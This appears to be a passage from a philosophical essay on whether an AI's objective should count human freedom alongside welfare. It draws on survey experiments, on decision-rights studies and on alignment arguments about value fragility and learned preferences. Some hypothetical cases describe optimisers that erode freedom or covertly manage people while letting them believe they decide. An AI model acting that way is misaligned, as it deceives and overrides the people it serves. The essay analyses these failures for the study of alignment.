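Each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 54 and 50 percent is one student. More importantly, the reversed question makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing the bias, and about half of the students who knew nothing about the life outside still chose to leave. If attachment to the familiar were the only influence, and it kept people in the machine as reliably as it seems to keep them out, 84 percent would have stayed and only 16 percent would have left. This comparison is rough,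 because different students answered the two questions and Nozick's machine offers extra pleasure, but it suggests that reality attracted some of the students.

Weijers tried to make both lives equally familiar. Participants advised a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself far more there. Of about eighty students, 55 percent said that Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life, compared with 16 percent who would enter Nozick's machine. Status quo bias explains only part of this increase. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributed about 16 percentage points to removing irrelevant details from the scenario, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and another 12 to the stranger having already spent half his life in the machine.

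In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven changed the machine to a pill instead. While 29 percent of participants accepted a short version of Nozick's original offer, 53 percent accepted a pill that provided the pleasure. A pill is more familiar than a tank and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it also leaves people in touch with the world and changes only how they feel about it. So the result is what one would expect if people cared about contact with reality and would happily accept extra pleasure that didn't reduce it.

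### Friends, and equal pleasure

Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard's students may not have been biased, because leaving the machine would have meant losing everyone they knew, and it is reasonable to want to keep one's friends. Weijers recruited American participants online to test the importance of relationships. In one version of the story, the machine offered a much more enjoyable life, including the company of enhanced copies of the user's favourite people. Of 140 participants, 58 percent thought staying out would be best for them. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and were out of reach. Only 32 percent of this group would stay out.

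*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) concludes that people matter more than reality does. That seems right, but it gives hedonism little support. In the first version, the machine supplied the experience of having those friends, and most participants still turned it down, so many of them probably wanted the actual friends. The fall from 58 to 32 percent is harder to interpret. Those who changed their answer may have been staying in reality for real people who were now gone, or they may have expected to be lonely.

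All of these machines offered more pleasure than reality did. Someone who values both reality and pleasure could choose either life, depending on how large the difference is. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore rewrote the story about Boris so that he had enjoyed both lives equally in the past and would be equally happy in either from then on. Of 81 online participants, 73 said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

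This is the closest of these experiments to the comparison between Ruth and Vera, because it holds happiness equal. But it has a serious flaw: participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. This helps, but people who have just chosen an answer tend to look for reasons to justify it. Also, when choosing reality means giving up no happiness, anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism has a reason to choose it, just as a mere liking for beauty is enough reason to choose Moore's beautiful world.

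The results are consistent with people giving reality some weight, but not overriding weight. Nine in ten participants chose reality for Boris when he would lose no pleasure by it, and a little under half did when he would lose a great deal. Most participants came from rich, English-speaking countries, where people may be unusually keen on happiness. Dolan (2025), in *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference*, reports on a study that found the drive to put positive emotions above all else is largely confined to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. If so, people elsewhere might be less willing to give up reality for pleasure.

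### Paying to make the decision

The experiments on control use real money. A person who refuses to hand a decision to someone else may only expect the other to choose badly, so refusing doesn't by itself show that they value control for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) reports an experiment designed to avoid this problem. It paired 172 participants in Zurich, mostly students. One of each pair, the principal, started with the right to decide and could pass it to the other, the agent. Whoever had the right chose between two projects and decided how much effort to spend. More effort cost more and made success more likely.

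1. The principal chose a project and an effort level, in case she kept the decision.
2. She also named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand the decision over. The agent chose an effort level without seeing this number, so she couldn't use it to push him.
3. Her answers defined two lotteries, one for keeping the decision and one for handing it over at her own minimum. Since she had set the minimum herself, she should have been indifferent between the two.
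4. Later, she saw both lotteries again among many others, without learning where they came from. For each, she stated the smallest certain payment she would accept instead.

In one of the ten games, the principal received 220 points for a success if she had chosen the project, 190 if the agent had, and 100 for a failure. Whoever made the decision paid 36 points for a 60 percent chance of success. If the principal cares only about money and doesn't mind risk, 60 percent is her best choice, and keeping the decision is worth 0.6 × 184 + 0.4 × 64 = 136 points to her. She should hand it over as soon as the agent offers a 40 percent chance, because 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 is also 136. If she instead insists on 60 percent, she treats handing over the decision for 154 points as no better than keeping it for 136, so making the decision herself must be worth 18 points to her.

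Real people dislike risk, and many care what the other person earns. Step 4 accounts for both. A principal who sets a high minimum because she dislikes risk will dislike the same risk when she prices the lotteries, so that dislike can't make the two prices differ. They differ only if something about the decision mattered to her that was missing from the lotteries.

On average, principals valued the lottery for handing over control 16.7 percent more than the lottery for keeping it. Most of them put a positive value on deciding, and this value grew with the stakes, which suggests that they weren't just placing a small fixed value on having something to do. It was also larger when the principal's and agent's interests were closer, which is a little surprising because Bartling and colleagues had suspected that control might be attractive because of conflict.

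David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler used a simpler design in *The Control Premium* (2014). Participants could bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. They also reported how likely they thought each outcome was. Given those beliefs, people who only wanted the money would have bet on themselves 56 percent of the time, but participants did so 65 percent of the time. If they reported their beliefs honestly, overconfidence alone can't explain the difference, because it would show up in the reported beliefs too. But a participant who thought he was more likely to answer correctly than he reported would appear to be giving up money for control. The Zurich design avoids this problem because it never asks principals what they expect from the agent.

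### Whom do people want to keep the decision from?

People might pay to make a decision themselves because they don't want to be subject to another person, enjoy power, or want to carry out their own plans. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the Zurich experiment in France and Japan and tried to separate these motives. They analysed the choices of 274 principals in three groups. One group faced a human agent, another faced a computer program, and the third faced a program whose earnings went to a passive human.

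The original result held up. Principals valued the lotteries for handing over 13 to 25 percent more, depending on the country and the group, and 89 percent of them showed a difference in that direction. Comparing the groups gives an estimate for each motive, in points:

| Motive | How the experimenters isolated it | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from another person's decision | Human agent, minus program deciding for a human | −1.1 | −12.1 |
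| Power over another person | Program deciding for a human, minus program alone | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Self-reliance, or carrying out one's own decision | Program alone | 36.5 | 40.9 |

Only self-reliance was clearly different from zero. In France, people paid about as much to keep a decision from a program that picked its effort at random as to keep it from a person. In Japan, they paid about twice as much to keep it from the program as from a person. On this evidence, Vera might mind losing her decisions to a machine planner at least as much as to a human one.

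The figure for self-reliance is less certain because it includes everything that remains when no other human is involved. If people find the task confusing and set their minimum too high, the excess is counted as self-reliance. Ferreira and colleagues tested several alternative explanations and rejected them, but they acknowledge that the setting is abstract and demands a good deal of rationality. They also note that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design, found in 2017 that independence did matter. We can be fairly confident that people will pay to decide, but much less confident about their reasons.

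None of this conflicts with the view that interference wrongs people. Ruth can have a complaint against her brother that she wouldn't have against a fire, even if she would pay the same amount to prevent either.

### Can people have too many options?

Having the right to decide is different from having many options. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper made the best-known case against offering many options in 2000. They set up a tasting table in a grocery shop with either 24 jams or 6. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only 3 percent of those who stopped bought a jar, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one.

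Later experiments often failed to find such an effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments, with about 5,000 participants, in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010). The average effect was close to zero, but results varied widely, and some experiments found that people did better with more options. In *Choice Overload* (2015), Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman looked for a pattern in this variation and found that large assortments cause more trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, when people don't know what they like, and when they intend to choose something rather than just browse.

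So extra options don't usually leave people worse off, but they can under partly predictable conditions. This counts against Kreps's assumption that adding options never makes a menu worse. It is less of a problem for people who value freedom, for two reasons. First, the experiments mostly concern jams, chocolates and similar goods, and measure whether people buy something and how satisfied they are soon afterwards, which is a small part of how a life goes. Second, a shopper who faces six jams still makes her own choice. If she asks for a shorter list, shortening it respects her decision, whereas Vera's planner cut Vera's list to one item without asking.

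### From wanting freedom to its being good

Economists and philosophers use "intrinsic" differently. When Bartling and colleagues call the value of a decision right intrinsic, they mean that it goes beyond the payoffs in the lotteries. If a principal gives up 18 points because she enjoys being in charge, that counts as intrinsic value in their sense, but a hedonist would say she values control only for the pleasure it gives her. To show that people value control for its own sake, as philosophers use the term, an experiment would have to offer them the feeling of deciding without real control and see whether they objected.

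Weijers's surveys contain a comparison of this kind. In the 2011 story about Boris, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 students (60 percent) recommended the machine. In the 2012 version, people only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and 55 percent of students recommended it. A gap that small could easily be chance. There is little sign here that people care whether their choices are real, beyond whatever they feel about reality in general. But we can't conclude that they don't care, because the students came from different classes and a change of a few words in a long story is easy to miss.

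Even if better experiments showed that nearly everyone wants freedom for its own sake, it wouldn't follow that freedom is good. Most people value wealth, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, but nobody infers that a person who doesn't is making a mistake. A more modest argument is that the best explanation of why people want freedom for its own sake is that it is good. This argument has some force, but there are other possible explanations. For example, children who insisted on doing things themselves may have learned more, which would explain the desire whether or not freedom has final value. Sidgwick's explanation of why people love truth and beauty works in the same way.

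Even then, freedom could still be part of welfare. Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for Boris himself, so participants who chose reality were, if anything, treating it as part of his welfare. That is evidence against hedonism but not against welfarism. The experiments on control are even easier for a welfarist to accept. On a desire theory, a principal who wants to decide for herself is better off, other things equal, when she does, and the premium she pays roughly measures how much better off. A specification that aimed to satisfy her desires could therefore include her freedom without naming it, as long as it counted this desire along with her desire for money.

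## What a strong optimiser does with a welfare-only objective

People who run their own lives are often happier for it, so one might expect a system that aims only at happiness to look after their freedom too. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues that this holds only while the system is weak. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A system that aims only at happiness will promote freedom only if no other policy open to it produces more happiness.
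2. A weak system has few policies to choose from, and giving people a little more freedom is often the best of them.
3. A powerful system has many more policies to choose from, and the one that produces the most happiness probably includes little freedom.
4. So a powerful system that aims only at happiness probably won't promote freedom.

When someone says that people want freedom only because it makes them happy, Arbital recommends looking for "third alternatives", which are other things that would make people happy, and asking whether they would work better. In Arbital's extreme case, the system fills the world with brains set to maximum happiness.

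Step 3 is an empirical claim and could be false. If people could be really happy only when they decided things for themselves, even a powerful system would make them happiest by leaving them free. But a system powerful enough to change what makes people happy could make them happy without freedom.

The conclusion is also only a prediction. A hedonist can accept all four steps and deny that anything has gone wrong, since everyone is as happy as possible. To justify naming freedom, the argument needs the further premise that losing freedom would be bad even if people were happier without it.

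Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays made this line of argument well known, defends the extra premise by recounting a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock expected pills to replace the joy of scientific discovery, because they would be more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky answered that he would make sure never to take them. The pill is a third alternative, since it supplies the joy without the discovery. Yudkowsky takes a similar view of freedom. He cares whether people reached a happy state by their own efforts, and would consider the outcome worse if someone had secretly controlled them, even if nobody ever found out.

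A hedonist can reply that Yudkowsky has told us only what he wants, and that he might still be better off with the pill, since people sometimes refuse things that would make their lives go better. A hedonist can say the same about Nozick's machine, so the pill probably won't persuade anyone whom the machine didn't.

### Four policies

Suppose a system can treat people like Vera in four ways. It can restrict them clumsily by banning whatever is bad for most people, leave them free, advise them and let them decide, or manage their lives expertly, as Vera's planner does. "Welfare" here has its thin sense.

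| Policy | Welfare | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict clumsily | 5 | 3 |
| Leave free | 7 | 10 |
| Advise | 8 | 9 |
| Manage expertly | 9 | 1 |

A welfare maximiser that can only restrict people or leave them alone will leave them alone. This is the situation Mill had in mind when he held that people know their own good best. Once the system knows enough to give good advice, it advises people, and their freedom falls only from 10 to 9. Anyone watching so far would think it respected people's choices. Then it learns to manage their lives, and their freedom falls to 1. Its objective never changed, so its good record was no evidence of what it would do with a new option.

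Now add freedom to the objective with a weight w, so that each policy scores welfare + w × freedom. Advising scores 8 + 9w and managing scores 9 + w. Advising wins if

8 + 9w > 9 + w, which means 8w > 1, or w > 1/8.

Leaving people free scores 7 + 10w, which beats advising if

7 + 10w > 8 + 9w, which means w > 1.

If the weight on freedom is between 1/8 and 1, the system advises. Above 1, it withholds useful advice to protect the last point of freedom, which seems excessive. It never chooses clumsy restriction, because leaving people free scores higher on both welfare and freedom.

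The range from 1/8 to 1 is wide, but it depends on which policies the system has. If the system gets better at managing, so that it yields 13 points of welfare, advising wins only if w is more than 5/8. If managing yields more than 16, no weight makes advising the best policy, and the system will either manage people or leave them alone. This assumes that its advice doesn't improve, though a system that knew so much about Vera could presumably advise her better as well. The threshold depends on how much welfare people lose by having the last word, which is the gap between managing and advising. If that gap stays at one point, the threshold stays at 1/8.

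### Is there a general reason to expect this?

In the table, managing is best for welfare by stipulation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result that seems to show the same thing more generally. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but limited resources mean that they can't have as much as they like of all of them. A machine's objective includes only some of these attributes. If the machine optimises until it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the machine has settled on a state in which an omitted attribute is above its minimum. Lowering that attribute a little would free resources that the machine could use to raise an attribute its objective includes, so it wouldn't have settled there.

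If the objective includes happiness but not freedom, the theorem implies that freedom falls to its minimum. But the proof assumes that every attribute uses up resources, so that giving up some freedom always allows more happiness. This assumption is very close to step 3. Someone who thinks people can't be happy without freedom will reject the assumption, and the theorem gives them no reason to accept it.

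A strong optimiser that aims only at welfare can push freedom to its minimum, and whether the result is worse than what people have now depends on where they started. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with happiness and beauty that also works for freedom. Let x be happiness and y freedom. Neither can be below zero, and a state is possible only if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. If both goods count equally, the best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A system that aims only at happiness ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. That total of 4.25 is worse than the starting point if people had 3 of each, but slightly better if they had 2 of each.

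Neth therefore proposes that this kind of optimisation makes things worse than they are today when the objective omits some good that is now above its minimum and every possible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. Whether freedom meets the second condition depends on how much it matters. In the example that starts with 3 units each of freedom and happiness, the loss of all freedom outweighs the gain in happiness only if a unit of freedom is worth more than about 0.42 units of happiness, and a hedonist would value it at zero.

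### Putting freedom inside welfare

A welfarist may object that if autonomy is part of what makes Vera's life go well, then managing her life expertly isn't best for her welfare, and a system that understood welfare properly wouldn't do it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the third-alternatives argument refutes welfarism, but the developer still has to choose a weight. The choice is now part of the definition of welfare, where it is easier to overlook. If thick welfare is thin welfare plus v × freedom, where v is how much freedom contributes to a person's good, then advising gives people 8 + 9v and managing gives them 9 + v. As before, the system advises only if v is more than 1/8. If v is 0.1, managing gives Vera 9.1 and advising gives her 8.9, so the system manages her life even though its definition of welfare includes her freedom.

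Counting freedom as part of welfare makes its weight a claim about what is good for a particular person. The weight can therefore differ between Ruth and Vera, and on a desire theory it would depend on how each of them trades freedom against other things she wants. This approach also avoids Kaplow and Shavell's theorem. But somebody still has to find out what the weight is, or tell the system how to.

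Getting the list of goods right and the weights roughly right is not enough either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied systems whose objectives include everything people care about but trade those goods off differently. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant with an objective that counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The owners want a compromise, but for some weightings the agent buys the cheapest ingredients and gives up satisfaction completely. More generally, the paper shows that such a system can end up in any state where no good could increase without another decreasing. Managing is such a state, because no other policy in the table gives more welfare. So if a developer names freedom and gives it an arbitrary positive weight, that rules out only clumsy restriction.

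### Complexity, compression and fragility

Arbital uses freedom to introduce the broader thesis that no simple goal a developer could write down would make a powerful AI do acceptably well. The thesis allows for indirect instructions, such as telling the system to find out what people value. It rests on three claims, some of which support naming freedom more strongly than others.

The first is that what people value is *intrinsically complex*, meaning that it consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. In Arbital's example, a developer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the developer corrects it, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. The developer explains that relationships have to be real,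 and the AI asks what a good relationship is. Each of the developer's answers adds a fact that didn't follow from the earlier ones.

The dialogue is persuasive about happiness, but it doesn't count against welfarism. The developer is spelling out what it is for a life to go well, and a welfarist can agree that this takes a long time. The same is true of Frankena's list, which Arbital also uses. This complexity is a reason to distrust a short formula for welfare, but it doesn't show whether freedom is part of welfare or a separate good.

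The second claim, *incompressibility*, is that attempts to reduce these values to one elegant principle will fail. Arbital supports this with a counting argument. There are far fewer short strings of data than long ones, so most long strings have no shorter description. Arbital says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. That is true, but the actual proportion is far smaller, below one in a trillion trillion, because ten bytes are 80 bits. The 1 in 1,024 figure is roughly right for a saving of ten bits.

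The argument's weakness is that it concerns strings picked at random. English prose and tables of planetary positions compress very well because something orderly produced them. Human values came from evolution and culture, and how orderly their products are is an open question. If Sidgwick was right that people prize truth and freedom roughly in proportion to the happiness they bring, the list of human values compresses a good deal. Counting strings can't show whether he was right, so his reasons have to be examined.

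Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more careful attempt to say how much information a safe objective needs. They consider a highly capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes, and prove that under certain conditions the objective must carry at least

d / a bits of information about what people want.

Here d measures how far safe performance is from what the agent would achieve with an arbitrary objective, and a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. If d is 2 and a is one in a million, the objective needs at least two million bits, because the agent can't count on any particular good outcome being possible and so needs to recognise a great many.

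The theorem assumes that the agent learns nothing about other outcomes from knowing how good one outcome is. Values don't fit this assumption, because a single instruction such as "Give Vera her letters" settles something about an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and they argue that the number of bits would still be huge. But that depends on every group being hard to reach. If the agent can nearly always reach some broad group of acceptable outcomes, a is close to 1 and the minimum drops to about d. The outcomes in a real group that broad wouldn't all be equally good, so the number of bits needed is probably somewhere between d and the huge number.

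The third claim is that value is *fragile*. In Arbital's illustration, an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes that define worthwhile happiness produces none of the value, rather than 95 percent of it. Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine out of ten digits of a phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent like your friend. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*, on Read the Sequences, gives three examples. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. A mind that cared about the feeling of discovery, but not about discovering anything, would become its own experience machine. A mind that cared about everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

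Cross and colleagues show that small errors can be this bad. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. It rates three of them exactly as its human designers do, but gives its highest rating to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. They also prove that in a world that varies continuously, there is a disastrous objective within any margin of error. It matches the right objective except for a narrow spike at the worst possible state. But they point out that this objective is rather unnatural, and that their results don't show how likely training is to produce one.

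Omitting freedom may not destroy everything of value, even if some other omissions would. Consciousness seems to multiply the value of other goods, because most of them are worth little if nobody experiences anything. Freedom is more like one good among several. Vera's life has less in it than Ruth's, but few people would call it worthless. Suppose the right weight on freedom is 0.5. Advising is then worth 12.5 and managing 9.5, so a developer who omits freedom loses about a quarter of the value available. Including freedom at the wrong weight, such as 0.2 or 0.9, loses nothing, because the system still advises. Omitting freedom would come closer to destroying everything if, as Pellegrino holds, freedom enables other things to have their full value, because taking it away would also make Vera's marriage and carpentry worth less.

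### Optimising less hard

The third-alternatives argument is about a system that always finds and adopts the policy with the most welfare. Developers could build systems that optimise less strongly. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: under a fairly mild condition, however little information an objective has to carry, some objective, optimised to some limited degree, does better than the best uninformed policy.

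The four policies show how this can happen. Let the system choose each policy with probability proportional to e^(k × welfare), where k is the optimisation pressure. When k is zero, all four policies are equally likely. As k grows, the probability of choosing the policy with the most welfare approaches 1. Suppose again that freedom's true weight is 0.5, but the objective leaves it out.

| Pressure (k) | Average welfare | Average freedom | Average true value |
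|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| Unlimited | 9.0 | 1.0 | 9.5 |

Some optimisation pressure improves the outcome, but too much makes it worse than applying none. Freedom falls at every step, so moderate pressure helps only because welfare at first rises by more than freedom falls. Even the best row is well below the 12.5 that a system with the right weight would achieve.

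Cross and colleagues recommend research on *quantilizers*, which pick at random from, say, the best tenth of the available actions instead of always taking the best. A quantilizer that picked from the better half of the four policies would still manage people half the time. Neth suggests optimising until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better objective. This is sensible where people can tell that things are getting worse. But Vera is content, her neighbours are pleased and happiness is rising in every survey, so an overseer would notice the problem only if they were already keeping track of freedom.

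So the reply from limited optimisation is right about the size of the danger, but it doesn't remove the need to name freedom. It is most useful to a developer who has named freedom but isn't sure how much weight to give it.

### Do people value freedom for itself, and should they?

Yudkowsky says that he values freedom for its own sake, but people can be wrong about why they want things. A sceptic might argue that evolution gave people fairly simple drives, and that a drive for freedom would be complicated, since freedom depends on options one never takes. Perhaps people want the *feeling* of freedom, or just not to feel trapped. Someone who sincerely says they would fight to the death to stay out of a dungeon could want either freedom or the feeling of it, because a dungeon takes away both.

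The sceptic is right that such reports are weak evidence, and the experiments on control had the same problem. But the argument from simple drives would also imply that parents care only about feeling that their children are doing well, not about how the children actually do. Parents buy life insurance, which pays out when they can no longer feel anything. Some may buy it for peace of mind, but few would accept a pill that gave them the same peace of mind and left the children with nothing, so their wish seems to be about the children, however it arose.

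This dispute matters in practice because a strong optimiser can add a fifth policy, which is to manage Vera's life while letting her believe that she is making the decisions. If only the feeling counts, that policy might give her 9.5 points of welfare, and a system that aimed only at her happiness would prefer it to the other four.

If the sceptic is right, naming freedom has a drawback of its own. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable goal only by passing through an unpleasant state. The true reward is −1 for the intermediate state and 20 for the goal, but after each visit to the goal the agent has to wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the developers mistakenly set the reward for the intermediate state at 1, because people value getting there. If the wait is about a hundred steps, going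 for the goal gives an average reward of only about 0.2 per step. Staying in the intermediate state gives 1 per step, so the agent stays there for good, although its true reward is −1 at every step. Having options could be an intermediate state of this kind. A system that valued Ruth's options as an end might keep her from ever choosing a career, since choosing one would close off others.

Even if people value freedom for itself, it might not be good. Yudkowsky himself mentions past laws against oral sex, where legislators cared about something besides happiness, and says they would have done better to ask only what made people happy. A wiki entry on the forum LessWrong hypothesises that natural selection turned the pressures on our ancestors into separate drives, which now operate independently of their original purposes. That would explain why human wants don't reduce to one thing, but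 it would not show that all of them belong in a value specification.

Philosophers call arguments of this kind *evolutionary debunking arguments*. If evolution would have led people to prize something whether or not it was good, the fact that they prize it is poor evidence that it is good. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that these arguments limit what can count as a solution to the alignment problem. A welfarist who uses them against freedom faces the problem that evolution was at least as likely to make people prize pleasure. Hedonists usually answer that anyone in pain can tell directly that it is bad, without relying on an inherited belief. That may be true, but hedonism then rests on this claim about experience, and the debunking argument alone gives no reason to keep happiness on the list of goods and remove freedom.

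Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to alignment, which usually means giving rival moral views something like seats in proportion to their credibility. Simple averaging gives a rough idea of what uncertainty implies for the four policies. If a developer thinks there is a one in five chance that freedom has a separate weight of 0.9, and that otherwise it has none, the average weight is 0.18. This is more than 1/8, so the system should advise Vera and let her decide, even though the developer thinks freedom probably has no value of its own.

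## Can a learned objective pick up freedom without being told?

In the examples so far, a developer decided whether to write freedom into the objective. But many AI systems learn their objectives from what people choose, compare or write, and people plainly care about running their own lives. In the Zurich experiment, for example, participants gave up money to keep control of a decision. So perhaps a developer can leave freedom out of the objective and the system will learn to value it from the data.

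### Learning instead of listing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known case for this approach in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and treat people's behaviour as evidence about them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others had already expressed the idea mathematically in 2016 by introducing assistance games, in which a person and a machine share one objective but only the person knows what it is.

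Suppose Vera's planner assigns a probability of 0.8 to her giving freedom no weight and 0.2 to her giving it a weight of 0.9. As before, managing her life gives 9 points of welfare and 1 of freedom, and advising her gives 8 and 9. If the planner has to guess, it does best to advise, as the developer did with the same odds, and gets 9.62 points on average. If it can ask her first, it manages her life for 9 points if she doesn't care about freedom and advises her for 16.1 if she does. The average is then 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 16.1 = 10.42, so asking is worth 0.8 points. The planner therefore has a reason to consult Vera, even though nobody gave it a clause about freedom.

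That reason lasts only while the planner is uncertain, and it depends on what the planner is uncertain about. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, with a joke about a machine built to serve human preferences. The machine plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is, but learning about colours will never make it reconsider the paperclips. Likewise, a planner that is unsure only which trade and town would suit Vera will never check whether she wants a planner at all. Uncertainty can protect her freedom only if the planner considers the possibility that she wants to be free.

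Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tried to leave even more to people. He proposed that a powerful AI should begin from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only on wishes that largely agree. He rejected fixed lists of principles because human psychology has hundreds of drives, and a list of ten would lose the rest even if it worked perfectly. His example of such a loss is an AI that keeps people from harm at the cost of their liberty. His procedure has no list, but it includes "our wish for freedom" along with everything else people want. It should leave options open where humanity's course depends on decisions that people haven't made yet.

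How much freedom this gives an individual is less clear. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this could tell Fred, hand him box B, burn box A, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred learn from his mistake. Fred's wish for the diamond gives the helper no reason to tell him the truth rather than secretly move the diamond. The helper would have such a reason only if Fred also had a wish about how he is helped. Yudkowsky's procedure would count that wish, but the helper has to predict it. Similarly, Vera wouldn't take the job if she knew what the city was like, so the planner has no reason to deliver her letter unless she would also want to decide for herself.

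Yudkowsky expected people to prefer a small set of background rules to a system that optimised every detail of their lives. Such rules would protect much of Vera's freedom. But he left them out of the starting procedure because he was only guessing, and because rules are harder to remove later than to add. This is a serious argument against naming freedom, since a developer doesn't need to name it if people would choose it on reflection, and would be making a mistake on their behalf if they wouldn't.

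But somebody has to define the reflection, including how far to extrapolate and how people influence one another during it. Yudkowsky admits that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results. Whether freedom survives could therefore depend on a choice the developer made without thinking about freedom. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also find it far from clear how to put such abstract principles into practice.

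### Asking a language model

Language models offer a simpler way to avoid writing a list. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 showed that specifying human values was easier than Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had suggested. GPT-4 would say openly which outcomes were good, which takes more than understanding people, since an AI could understand them and still lie or stay silent. Barnett judged its answers nearly as reliable as an average person's. On this view, developers could soon use such answers as a function for rating outcomes, and the complexity of human values would show only that an AI has to learn them, because nobody can write them all down by hand.

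In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgments. He said the hard part was getting human values into its preferences, and that the complexity of those values made this harder. Another commenter summarised Barnett's side by saying that "call GPT and ask it what's good" is a very short instruction. Someone answered that phoning a random stranger is a short instruction too. That comparison is unfair because, as a further reply explained, a stranger would be slow and lack context, while a language model built into the system could be fast and have the context it needs. Vojta Kovarik put the remaining problem well, granting that current models do care about people's preferences but asking whether powerful ones would still do so under much more optimisation pressure, without caring about other things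 as well.

Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and a current one can explain at length what Vera's planner took from her, but that ability doesn't determine how much weight her freedom gets. Stephen McAleese pointed out in the same discussion that a preference model starts as a copy of a language model, so it should contain everything the language model knows. That includes the concept of freedom, but the comparisons used in training determine how much the concept affects the score.

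By Barnett's argument, naming freedom is also easier. If a model understands what it means to let people make their own decisions, a developer can ask for that in one sentence, without defining it first.

### When welfare and freedom rise together

To learn from people's choices how much they care about freedom, a system needs a model of how they choose. The most common one in AI research, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to e^(b × its expected utility), where b measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. The rule for optimising less hard has the same form.

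Suppose a person's utility is W + wF, where W is welfare in the thin sense, F is freedom and w is the weight she gives it. She compares two options, x and y. Let dW be how much more welfare x offers, and dF how much more freedom. Then

log(probability of x / probability of y) = b(dW + w × dF).

Now suppose that the two goods always rise and fall together, so that dF = k × dW in every comparison the system sees. Putting this into the formula gives

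b(dW + w × k × dW) = b(1 + wk) × dW.

The system can observe dW and how often people choose x, so it can work out b(1 + wk). But it can't separate b from w. People who care a lot about freedom and choose carelessly look just like people who care only about welfare and choose carefully. For example, if k is 2 and the data show that b(1 + wk) is 2, all of these fit perfectly:

| Reliability (b) | Weight on freedom (w) | b(1 + 2w) | Best of the four policies |
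|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Manage expertly |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | Advise |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Leave free |

More data of the same kind won't help the system choose between the rows, so it has to choose on some other basis. If it favours simple explanations, it will probably choose the first row, which needs only one good.

Comparisons that break the pattern do help. If Vera chooses between two workshops that leave her equally free, dF is zero and her choices reveal b. The system can then work out w from the other data, as long as she is equally reliable in both kinds of choice. Choices where the two goods conflict give evidence about w without this assumption. Managing offers 1 more point of welfare than advising and 8 fewer of freedom, so the formula becomes b(1 − 8w). For any b above zero, people will choose advising more than half the time if w is above 1/8, and less than half the time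 if it is below.

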